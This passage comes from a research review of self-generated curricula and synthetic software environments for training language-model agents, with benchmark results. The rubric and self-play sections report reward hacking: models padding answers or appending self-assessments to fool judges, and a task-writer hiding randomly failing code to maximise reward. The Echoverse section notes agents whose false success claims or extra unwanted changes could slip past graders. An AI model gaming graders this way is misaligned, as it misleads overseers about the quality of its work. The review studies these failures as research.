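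The gain is small, though, at 2.4 points on a model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On the five mathematics contests where the researchers averaged 16 runs, it was only about 1.5 points, and much of the rest came from tests that they ran once. The comparison may also overstate EvoEnv's advantage somewhat. The 7.6-point drop under DAPO suggests that the training damaged the model, and a better-tuned run on fixed problems might have done less harm.

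The environments are narrow. The Instruct run produced 840 accepted environments from the ten seeds, but 68% of them involved number theory, as one would expect from a system that accepts only what short programs can check. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) gets more out of such environments by feeding the output of one into another, which produces a combination that is also checkable. This makes the puzzles longer and more varied but doesn't produce other kinds of tasks.

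### Writing one task at a time

Two earlier systems also used code to check what a model had written, but the model wrote single tasks instead of programs that produce many. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model write short Python programs and inputs for them, then ran each program to get the output. The model practised predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program to fit examples. If a program multiplies two whole numbers, predicting that 43 and 47 give 2,021 takes careful arithmetic, whereas finding 43 and 47 from 2,021 is hard but easy to check. This example has a loophole, since 1 and 2,021 would also pass.

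The checks were lighter than EvoEnv's. A program had to run without error, avoid certain risky software packages and give the same output twice. The reward for writing a task was one minus the model's pass rate on it, or zero if the model never solved it, so the hardest solvable tasks earned the most.

Starting from one trivial program, this practice raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems reached 48.6. The mathematics score alone rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Some of the gain probably came from ability the raw model already had but did not show, since a sister model with ordinary instruction training scored 46.7. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by only 3.2 points, less than with practice on fixed mathematics problems.

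In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) used tasks closer to office work. Their model explored simulated settings that people had built, such as the order system of an online shop, and wrote tasks like exchanging an item. Each task came with a checking program, an example solution that had to pass the check, and three examples of failure that had to fail it. Only 5.2% of the tasks that Llama-3.1-8B wrote met these requirements, but training on them raised its average success rate on existing test tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model judged success itself, reached 12.9%.

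Most of that improvement came from web browsing and calculation. Success in the shop rose from 8.9% to 13.0%, and in airline bookings from 2.5% to 4.2%. One of the researchers also reviewed 50 attempts by hand. The failure examples had eliminated cases in which the checker passed bad work, but many tasks were still impossible as written. For example, a customer might ask to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. Running code can show that a solution passes the check, but not that the instruction contains enough information for anyone to find that solution.

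### Work that has no cheap check

Wei lists five properties that make a task good for training: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. The subset-sum problem has essentially all of these properties, while much professional work has few.

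A program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and that the quotations are accurate. Finding out whether the brief persuades a judge takes months, and the outcome also depends on the facts and the other side's lawyers, so a poor brief can win. Planting errors helps with part of the problem. An AI system could take a sound brief, insert a misquoted precedent or a contradiction, and train a model to find it. This would teach the model to catch errors, but not to decide which argument to lead with.

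A product decision is harder to check. If a software company drops its free version, it can measure its revenue a year later, but it can't rerun the year with the other choice. A simulated market would give an answer in seconds, and its grader would be as fixed and consistent as EvoEnv's, but the simulation's author would have decided how customers behave. Reed's argument about markets describes this case. Forethought's reply, that hard challenges are easier to construct and verify than to solve, is well supported for puzzles but doesn't help when the outcome that would settle the question hasn't happened yet.

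Choosing a research direction falls somewhere in between. If an AI researcher proposes a faster way to train a model, a test run can show whether it works. But checking whether a new kind of memory for language models is worth a year of work means doing that work, and a failure may only mean that someone carried out a good idea badly. Wei makes the same point with a diet of bison and broccoli, which would take years to evaluate even though anyone can propose it in a moment. The fourth premise of the research-led forecast, that AI researchers can make the tasks from which their successors learn, is therefore better supported for the engineering side of AI research than for research taste.

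Preparation can make checking easier. Wei mentions answer keys and test suites. A developer could similarly collect old lawsuits or research projects, hide the outcomes and grade a model's predictions. Such tasks depend on records of what people did, so they provide little evidence about options that nobody tried.

A language model could also do the checking. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicted that people will attach machine-checked lists to their documents, covering points such as accuracy and consistency, and that checking will spread from proofs and code to all knowledge work. The evidence so far is less encouraging when a model has to supervise its own learning. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of about 10% when a small model trained on logic puzzles with definite answers. After training on open-ended questions,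 it gained only 1.6% and 2.9% on two mathematics tests. The most likely reason is that the model couldn't reliably tell good reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, though the difference between the two sets of questions may also have contributed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models check facts better than they produce them only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) contrasts learned checkers with the software that checks formal mathematical proofs, which can't be influenced by flattery.

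### Rubrics as a partial answer

Rubrics are meant to turn a vague judgement into several narrower ones. A rubric for a legal brief might give three points for dealing with the strongest precedent against the client, two for a clear request to the court and one for accurate citations. In the standard method, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes it, a language model scores each criterion separately and the weighted scores are added up. If a model could write good rubrics as well as apply them, it could set itself tasks in law or consulting without a program to check for the right answer.

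The measured quality of model-written rubrics depends on the test. In *RubricBench* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3.2's score as a judge rose from 38.8% to 57.8% when it wrote its own rubrics, but human-written rubrics added about another 26%. That gap was about the same for small and leading models, which suggests that the judges could apply criteria well enough but failed to identify the ones that mattered. *AdaRubric* (2026) found a much smaller gap. Five experts rated its generated rubrics for web and tool tasks at 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, within 0.4 points of expert-written ones, although the generated rubrics sometimes missed unusual cases. These results are compatible, because a rubric can look sensible to an expert and still lead a judge to the wrong verdict. *RubricBench* is more relevant to training, because the model learns from the verdict. *RUBAS* (2026), which compared rubrics for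 the safety of AI agents, found that models and people broadly agreed but that the human-revised rubric was generally stricter.

Lenient or incomplete rubrics are a problem because training exploits them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where bias stands for such things as a weakness for long or flattering answers. Noise tends to cancel out over many attempts. Bias doesn't, so if padding raises the score, the model learns to pad. Earlier work that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites had already caught models adding long assessments of their own answers to fool the judge.

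*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested this by training models on medical and science rubrics and having a second, stronger judge grade the answers too. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step made the rubrics harder to exploit and improved the stronger judge's scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that models trained on its improved rubrics did better on three general tests, and that longer or more heavily formatted answers did not explain the gains. Neither method makes a rubric as reliable as a program that checks arithmetic.

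*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) bases its rubrics on expert human writing, including sections of academic papers. Its method learns criteria that separate the experts' writing from the model's own drafts, trains the model on those criteria, and repeats the process until it can find no difference. This greatly improved writing quality, though the learned rubrics still didn't capture everything that made the experts' writing good. The approach needs a supply of expert work for each kind of task, and the comparison yields no new criteria once the model's drafts are indistinguishable from the experts'. Developers would need another source of truth to build a grader that could take a model beyond the experts, such as the rules of chess used to train AlphaZero.

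## Whether a self-made curriculum keeps producing useful tasks

A model that can write one good task still has to keep writing good ones as it improves. The tasks must get harder at the right pace and keep covering new skills, and their answers must stay correct. Otherwise, the model will eventually stop improving, even with more computing power.

### Environments that change with the learner

Researchers worked on this problem before language models could write their own tasks. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses, with one walker for each course. From time to time, POET copied a course with small random changes, such as wider gaps or taller stumps. It kept a copy only if the current walkers found it neither too easy nor too hard, and it preferred copies unlike earlier courses. It also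 tested walkers on each other's courses and replaced a course's walker if another did better. POET solved some courses that walkers trained directly on them from scratch could not, because the necessary skill came from practice on a different course. But the courses had limited variety because people had chosen the few kinds of obstacle.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the random changes with a program, PAIRED, that learns to design environments. Rewarding such a designer whenever the learner fails doesn't work, because impossible environments would earn the most. PAIRED rewards it for regret instead:

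regret = best achievable score − learner's score

Suppose the designer can build two mazes. In the first, walls surround the exit, so the best achievable score and the learner's score are both 0. In the second, a good route scores 0.9 and the learner scores 0.2. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score, so it is 0 in the first maze and 0.7 in the second. A designer rewarded for low scores would build the first maze, while one rewarded for regret would build the second. Once the learner masters the second maze, regret there falls to 0 and the designer has to find a different maze. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second learner and uses its score as an estimate.

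The pass-rate targets in newer systems are closely related to regret. If a task is guaranteed to have a solution and the grader gives either 0 or 1, the best possible score is 1, so regret is one minus the pass rate. Absolute Zero used the same quantity to reward its task-writer for solvable tasks.

### R-Zero's rise and decline

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tested a loop with no human-written questions and no outside check on the answers. R-Zero makes two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. In each round the challenger trains first. The solver answers each of its questions ten times, and the challenger earns

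1 − 2 |*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them match. R-Zero subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. It treats the most common answer as correct and trains the solver on the result.

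The table shows results for a model with four billion parameters. The mathematics score is an average over seven tests. Huang and colleagues estimated how many of R-Zero's answer labels were right by comparing samples of them with answers from the outside models GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
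| Untrained | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

About five-sixths of the total gain came in the first round. The score fell in the fourth round, and *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that it dropped to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to its starting value. Larger models took longer to start declining, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters was already declining after the first round.

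Label accuracy falls because R-Zero's challenger looks for questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. The questions also became harder, as intended. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Labels can improve instead when questions come from an existing pool. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that a model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds of training.

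Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline, though. The smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving with fewer than half of its labels correct.

### Questions that only look new

Repetition is another likely cause. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the challenger can reuse last round's questions or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into an equivalent one about cars and wheels. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o classified 71% of R-Zero's new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at the start and 84% by the end.

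R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's loop but stores the questions from every round. A separate model translates each question into a short program for solving it, replacing names like "rabbits" with neutral variables, and R-Diverse compares the programs. The challenger loses reward if a question is too similar to any single earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. The solver also trains on some old questions so that it doesn't lose the ability to solve them.

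With these changes the four-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. Removing the memory lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and removing the program-based comparison lowered it by 2.1. Difficulty stayed on target, with the solver getting between 47% and 51% of each new set right. R-Diverse improved even though it still takes its labels from a majority vote, so repetition probably caused much of the damage in R-Zero. But the last two rounds added only 1.9 points, and GPT-4o still classified 53% of the final questions as repeats.

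### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero also suffers from model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on their own output. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. If none does, the successor never learns about the disease and can't pass it on. Rare material disappears first, and the losses add up over generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) by training each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's text. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text.

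In the basic version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added the new output to the real data and to all the earlier output. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations *n*. Adding to it makes the error proportional to

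1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never reaches 1.65, however many generations there are. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

An outside check helps because it brings in information that the model lacks. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) prevented the loss of performance by selecting the better synthetic examples, both in a matrix calculation and in news summaries. Training with a reliable grader is a strict version of this selection. Absolute Zero and EvoEnv check answers by running code, so model collapse threatens them less than it threatens R-Zero.

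However, checking correctness does not preserve variety, so EvoEnv also tests for novelty. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed a loss of variety in formal mathematics, where software checks every proof. With one common training method, the solver's attempts became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The task-writer then received no reward for any problem and stopped learning. A different training method avoided this.

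### Self-play on software bugs

Basing tasks on existing material is another way to keep them varied. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a single 32-billion-parameter model alternately break and repair real software projects. To write a task, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and deletes code or undoes past changes. It then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. Programs check that the chosen tests passed before the damage, that some now fail, and that every file the model changed contributes to the failure. When repairing a project, the model gets the damaged code and a description of the missing tests, and has to make all the tests pass. Its failed repairs become further tasks because they contain the kind of mistakes programmers make by accident.

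Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real bugs, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The scores have a typical error of about two points. At every stage the model did better than a copy that practised on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. Another copy, which practised only on bugs saved from earlier runs, also did worse, so writing fresh bugs helped. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without further instructions, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and learned less from them.

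Rewarding the model for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues think a pass rate from eight attempts is too noisy for a task-writer to learn much from. The tasks still changed as the solver improved, because the same model wrote and solved them.

Wei and colleagues don't think such a loop should run without limit. A task-writer can earn its full reward without teaching anything, whereas a chess player can't keep winning without playing well. For example, the writer could add code that fails at random 80% of the time and hide it so well that the solver can't find it. The pass rate would then stay at 20% whatever the solver learned, and that is roughly the rate that earns the writer the most reward. A writer with fewer options could set longer and longer multiplications. The solver would always fail at some length, so the difficulty would look ideal while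 the lessons stayed the same. Measuring regret wouldn't reveal this problem either, because a perfect solver could still do every multiplication.

The proposed remedy is to base tasks on large amounts of varied real code and to keep the task-writer close to its original instructions. This makes the self-play more limited than AlphaZero's. For the research-led forecast, it means that more computing power alone may not extend the loop, and that a person or an AI researcher would have to keep finding suitable material.

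### Choosing the difficulty of each task

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, set the difficulty with a formula instead of training the task-writer. Their tasks involve work at a computer's command line, such as repairing a service or processing files. Envs-FORGE measures the model's pass rate on each of 100 seeds and considers making the task harder, easier or merely different, either within the same skill or by moving to a neighbouring one. It predicts the new pass rate *p* for each option and scores the option as

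exp(−(*p* − 0.5)² / 0.08)

For a seed task with a 20% pass rate, Envs-FORGE assumes that an easier version within the same skill would have a 45% pass rate, which scores 0.97. A different task of equal difficulty would score only 0.32. A language model then rewrites the instruction, files, solution and tests together, and Envs-FORGE keeps the new task only if the solution passes the tests.

A 35-billion-parameter model improved on three benchmarks after training on 100 of these tasks. The table compares Envs-FORGE with the best of three fixed recipes, each of which treats every seed alike and also produced 100 tasks.

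| Benchmark | Untrained on these tasks | Best fixed recipe | Envs-FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| tb-core (command-line work) | 40.0% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| tb-2.0 (command-line work) | 23.0% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 75.8% | 77.1% |

Most of the gain came from having suitable tasks, and choosing the difficulty for each seed added one to two and a half points. Wu and colleagues assumed the shifts in pass rate rather than measuring them, though agents often miss the difficulty they aim for. Their experiment used a single batch of tasks, so it supports steering difficulty but doesn't show that the loop can continue for many rounds.

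### The longest run

The longest published run in which a language model kept improving by training on tasks it wrote itself appears to be Bailey and colleagues' work on formal proofs, which lasted more than 200 rounds and produced over six billion tokens. (Wei and colleagues' run used about 2.5 billion tokens but a much larger model, so it may have needed more computing.) Bailey and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model 3,323 problems, mostly from human mathematics collections. In each round, one copy of the model, the task-writer, wrote a simpler related problem for each problem that a second copy, the solver, had not yet solved. The solver attempted each original and new problem eight times. The task-writer received a higher reward for problems that the solver proved rarely but at least once, and for problems that a third copy, the guide, rated as relevant and cleanly stated.

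When the model practised only on the original problems, it never solved 1,346 of them. When it also practised on self-written problems, it eventually solved almost 10% of those 1,346. After 6.3 million attempts, it had solved more problems overall than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller model, which had practised on the same problems for 200 rounds.

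To estimate where progress would stop, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved after *C* attempts:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the point at which the model has covered half the distance between them, and *B* sets how quickly progress slows. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, about seven points higher than without self-written problems. If this extrapolation holds, the run would level off with roughly a third of the problems unsolved. The measure counts any problem the model has ever proved, so it can't fall as R-Zero's score did. But the solver's current success on the original problems also rose steadily, which suggests it wasn't forgetting.

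Variations on the experiment show what kept the solver improving. When the writer invented problems without seeing the unsolved ones, many were suitably hard, but they didn't help the solver with the original problems at all. Without the guide, the writer drifted towards long statements of the form "this or that or that", which eventually made up more than 80% of its problems. The fitted ceiling without the guide was 65.5%, only slightly different from the ceiling with it, given that such estimates varied by about 1.1 points. When the writer was kept frozen, the solver soon exhausted the kinds of problem the writer could produce.

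The supply of outside material may also explain some other plateaus. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model for geospatial reasoning improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds on a fixed set of questions, but the gains had nearly stopped by the end. They resumed when the researchers enlarged the set. Model size also matters. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that small models levelled off early when practising with software tools, while a larger one was still improving. All these models are small by current standards, so their plateaus may come too early to predict what a leading model would do.

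The 200-round run still relied on people at an important point. Bailey and colleagues first did a long trial run, read the problems that the writer produced, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. The loop did not make this correction itself, though an automated AI researcher might be able to. The guide also stayed frozen afterwards. Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to learn on the hardest problems, because the useful intermediate problems change as the solver improves. *J-Zero* (2026) proposes such a loop, training the judge alongside the task-writer and the solver because a fixed judge may limit how far they can improve.

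## Machine-built simulations of software and office work

Office work mostly consists of changing records, such as booking a room, approving an invoice or moving a meeting, and each change affects what a worker can do next. A model needs a working application to practice this, since puzzles and proofs don't teach it. Real applications are rarely suitable because most require a login, every attempt would alter somebody's account, and nobody could restore that account before the next attempt. Developers therefore train models on copies, and language models can now write most of a copy.

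### Executable and learned simulations

An executable simulation is ordinary software, with a database that holds its state and code that determines how each action changes it. If an agent cancels a hotel booking, the code marks the booking as cancelled and the room appears as free in every later search. In a learned simulation, a language model replaces the application. It predicts what the application would show next from what the agent has done so far, so a cancellation produces a plausible confirmation.

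DreamGym (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a learned simulation. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as distilling the behaviour of an existing environment into a model, which lets agents practise cheaply without the original.

The main danger is that the model invents things. Twenty steps after the cancellation it may show the room as occupied again, or it may accept a payment from an empty account. A grader can't look up the true state, because the only record is text that the model wrote. If the simulator is a large model, running it at every step also makes training slow and expensive.

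Executable simulations behave consistently, but this means their bugs recur too. If the date field in a simulated application ignores every click, every task that needs the field fails, however well the agent works. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to avoid a useful feature because it happened to be broken in training. Executable simulations also handle only the actions that their author foresaw, whereas a learned simulation can respond to almost anything, including an angry email.

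### A thousand applications from a hundred names

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Agent World Model, a pipeline from February 2026, to build 1,000 executable environments. GPT-5 did the writing at every stage. It wrote the tasks before the software, and the tasks determined what each application had to contain.

1. **Scenarios.** The researchers supplied the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 used them as examples to invent further applications, such as a manager for veterinary practices and a display for restaurant kitchens. Filters removed near-duplicates, limited common types such as online shops, and rejected news sites and encyclopedias, whose value lies in content that a model can't usefully make up.
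2. **Tasks.** GPT-5 wrote ten tasks for each application. Each had to include every detail needed to carry it out, and the agent is already logged in.
3. **Database.** GPT-5 worked out which tables the tasks require and filled them with records. A task about cancelling an order, for example, needs a table of orders with a status column, and at least one order to cancel.
4. **Tools.** The agent sees no screen. It calls tools, which are named functions such as one that looks up a product. GPT-5 specified the tools and then wrote the Python code that makes them read and change the database.
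5. **Graders.** For each task, GPT-5 wrote code that compares the database before and after an attempt. GPT-5 then acts as a judge. It reads this comparison together with the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent completed the task, completed part of it or failed, or whether the environment was at fault.

At the coding stages, the pipeline runs GPT-5's code and returns any error messages to the model so it can try again, up to five times.

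An average environment has 35 tools, about 2,000 lines of code and 18 or 19 database tables. It has only about 130 records, or seven per table, so an agent never has to search through thousands of old orders as an office worker might. Generation cost $57.09 per 100 samples. If one sample is one environment, that is 57 cents each, compared with about $20,000 for a human-built copy of an ordinary website. The human-built copy also has pages to click through, which these environments lack.

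The code often has bugs even when it runs. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, found bugs in 74% of them and judged that 14% of the tasks were blocked. Many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs, and only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger coding model, wrote the environments, 99% of the programs ran, but a review still found bugs in 89% of them.

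Blocked tasks also make difficulty hard to measure. Each of the three models that Wang and colleagues trained left between 24% and 28% of its training tasks unsolved. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible.

### Results on tests the environments were not built for

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 526 of the environments. They also trained copies of the models on the same tasks and tools in a simulation where GPT-5 predicted what each tool would return. They made a further comparison with EnvScaler, a set of 191 executable environments whose makers started from existing collections of tasks.

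The table gives success rates in percent. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench consists of customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools for jobs such as navigation and financial analysis.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Before training | GPT-5 simulation | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
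| BFCLv3 | 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe | 8 billion | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14 billion | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

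Agent World Model improved every model on every test and beat the learned simulation each time. The learned simulation helped in four cases, hurt in four and made no difference in one. This is good evidence for running real code where code can represent the application, but weaker evidence against learned simulations in general. The simulation tested here used GPT-5, a general-purpose model, and a system like DreamGym, which distils a particular environment, might do better.

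Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On BFCLv3, the eight-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the tasks that need the fewest tool calls but by only 1.1 points on those that need the most. The tests also required the same unusual tool-calling format that the models were trained on, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with that format. On MCP-Universe, the largest gain was about 20 solved tasks instead of 12, out of roughly 180.

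EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench, though its eight-billion-parameter model lost 17 points on BFCLv3. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's starting tasks overlap with τ²-bench. If so, the comparison shows that results depend heavily on choosing starting material close to the intended work.

The smallest model became much worse at the tests after training on only ten environments. It improved substantially with 100 and further with 526.

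Combining the judge with code checks also raised scores. With the eight-billion-parameter model, the BFCLv3 score was 55.5% when the judge read only the record of the attempt, 60.0% when code alone decided, and 65.9% with both. In one attempt, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later tool call succeeded, so the record looked fine, but the real event in the database hadn't changed. In another attempt, the agent did what the task required without changing the database, and code alone would have counted this as a failure.

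### Starting from answers or from rules

*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds environments starting from questions with known answers. Suppose the question is which of two cities will be warmer on Saturday. A language model splits it into two weather look-ups and a comparison, which needs no tool. For each look-up, the model describes a suitable tool, writes the code and runs it, and the pipeline accepts the tool only if its output contains the known answer. The pipeline then merges the two weather tools into one that covers both cities.

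The known answers to the smaller questions also serve for grading. If there are *n* smaller questions and the agent answers *s* of them with *c* tool calls, its reward is essentially

2*s* / (*n* + *c*)

Answering three of four questions with six calls therefore earns 0.6, and doing so with four calls earns 0.75. Tian and colleagues found that training collapsed when they used either part of the formula alone. The agent made more and more calls when rewarded only for the share of questions answered, and too few when rewarded only for efficiency.

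Before this practice, the models imitate recorded examples of tool use. At this stage, ASTRA combines executable and learned simulation, drawing on documentation for 19,036 tools. The agent uses a working tool where one is available. Otherwise, a model generates the responses, with a 20% chance that a call fails, as calls to real services sometimes do.

On the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, which requires several rounds of tool use, ASTRA raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 44.5% to 48.5% through imitation, and then to 58.1% through practice in the executable environments. Agent World Model raised the score of a model of the same family and size from 47.0% to 51.9% on the same part, although the two set-ups differ. On ACEBench, another test, nearly all of ASTRA's gain came from imitation. ASTRA's method suits tasks that look up information better than tasks that change records, because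 each tool is built to return a known answer. Its check also doesn't establish that the tool responds sensibly to any other request.

AutoEnv generates small game-like environments from themes, mainly for testing agents. A language model turns each theme into rules, and coding agents write the program along with a generator for new levels. These environments are further from office work, but Zhang and colleagues reported how many failed at each stage. Of 100 themes, 90 led to a program that ran, 87 of those programs could produce valid levels, and 65 of those passed a check on the scoring. The average cost was $4.12 per theme, or about $6.30 for each of the 65 environments.

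The scoring check compares two agents, one with a stronger model. If the weaker agent consistently scores higher, AutoEnv discards the environment because its rewards are probably close to random. This is an easy way to find meaningless scoring, but it can't show that the rewarded skill is useful.

### How Echoverse builds and checks an application

Echoverse, which Microsoft researchers presented in July 2026, produces far fewer environments but puts much more into each. Ten of its twelve worlds (environments with their tasks and graders) each copy a different kind of application, such as email, banking, healthcare administration or holiday lodging. The agent sees web pages and has to click and type. The other two worlds each train a single skill, either choosing dates or setting search filters, on hundreds of differently designed pages.

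Pandya and colleagues aim to build environments that are what they call deep, meaning that an agent can carry out every process the tasks require from start to finish, and that each process leaves a precise effect in the database. For example, if the tasks involve transfers, a simulated bank needs the balances, permissions and histories that transfers affect, but it doesn't need every feature of a real bank.

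People first write seeds that describe typical situations, tasks and features. AI agents expand these into a specification and then into a list of claims that a program or agent can check. One claim might be that cancelling a meeting removes it from both participants' calendars. The agents then write the database, the underlying program and the web pages.

Agents with different roles divide the work, so that none is the only judge of its own output. Builders write the application. Verifiers check each claim about it by operating it through a browser and inspecting the database. Triagers group failures that seem to have a common cause, and fixers repair that cause, undoing the repair if it breaks something else. An environment moves on when at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains. People supervise the process and run their own quality checks.

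Some of the data is real. The lodging application contains about 3,700 listings from a public collection of Airbnb data, and the forum contains 2.55 million comments from a public source. The pipeline generates the email, banking and health records, for which no rich public source exists.

Agents then write tasks about things that exist in the database. A verifier checks whether each task is possible by using the application and reading its code and data. Echoverse can therefore keep very hard tasks that a filter requiring at least one success would discard along with the impossible ones.

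A language model grades the agent, using a method that depends on the task. If the agent has to find information, the model compares its reply with an answer taken from the database, and accepts rounded figures such as $288 for $287.62. If the agent has to change something, the model compares the actual changes to the database with the intended one. For these tasks the model isn't shown the agent's account of what it did, so a false claim of success can't affect the grade. But the model ignores additional changes, so an agent that made the right booking and also cancelled somebody else's would pass. This is a serious gap if the aim is to train careful office workers.

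### Repairing the environment before training the model

A failed attempt can mean that the agent made a mistake, that the application is broken, that the task is impossible or that the grader is wrong. Before Echoverse uses failures to decide what the model should practise, it sends them back to its verifiers and triagers. If the environment, task or grader seems to be at fault, the fixers repair it. The fixers are not allowed to make a task easier just to raise the pass rate.

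In the lodging application, the control for setting the number of guests looked normal to people, but agents couldn't operate it reliably. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. In the forum, repairing the pages and making them load faster raised the number of tasks solved in one group of 37 from 0 to 36. The chat application's grader no longer matched its data, and fixing the mismatch raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%. Before these repairs, a model trained in any of the three simulations would have received failing scores for good work.

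After two rounds of repair to the lodging world, the success rate of a model trained on it rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. But Pandya and colleagues tested each version of the model in the version of the world it was trained on. Some of the increase must come from a fairer test, since even an unchanged model would score higher once bookings registered correctly. They argue that this effect can't be separated from the effect of better training because a repaired application allows new tasks. Testing both models on the repaired version would still have shown how much the training had improved.

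In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks in all twelve worlds. A nine-billion-parameter model then learned to imitate the 21,009 attempts that the graders accepted. Its average success rate rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. On email tasks, the smaller model outperformed GPT-5.4, 81.1% to 74.5%, probably partly because it had copied only GPT-5.4's successes.

Pandya and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model in five of the worlds. Its score on 125 unseen tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. The final database state determined success, but a second model also rewarded individual steps, because a single score for an attempt of up to 50 steps gives little information about which steps were useful.

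### Shallow environments and the limits of repetition

Pandya and colleagues tested whether depth matters by building a shallow and a deep world for each of two public websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face. The shallow worlds had short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep worlds early actions affected what the agent could do later. The researchers trained models on similar amounts of data from each kind and tested them on the real sites.

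| Real website | Before training | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

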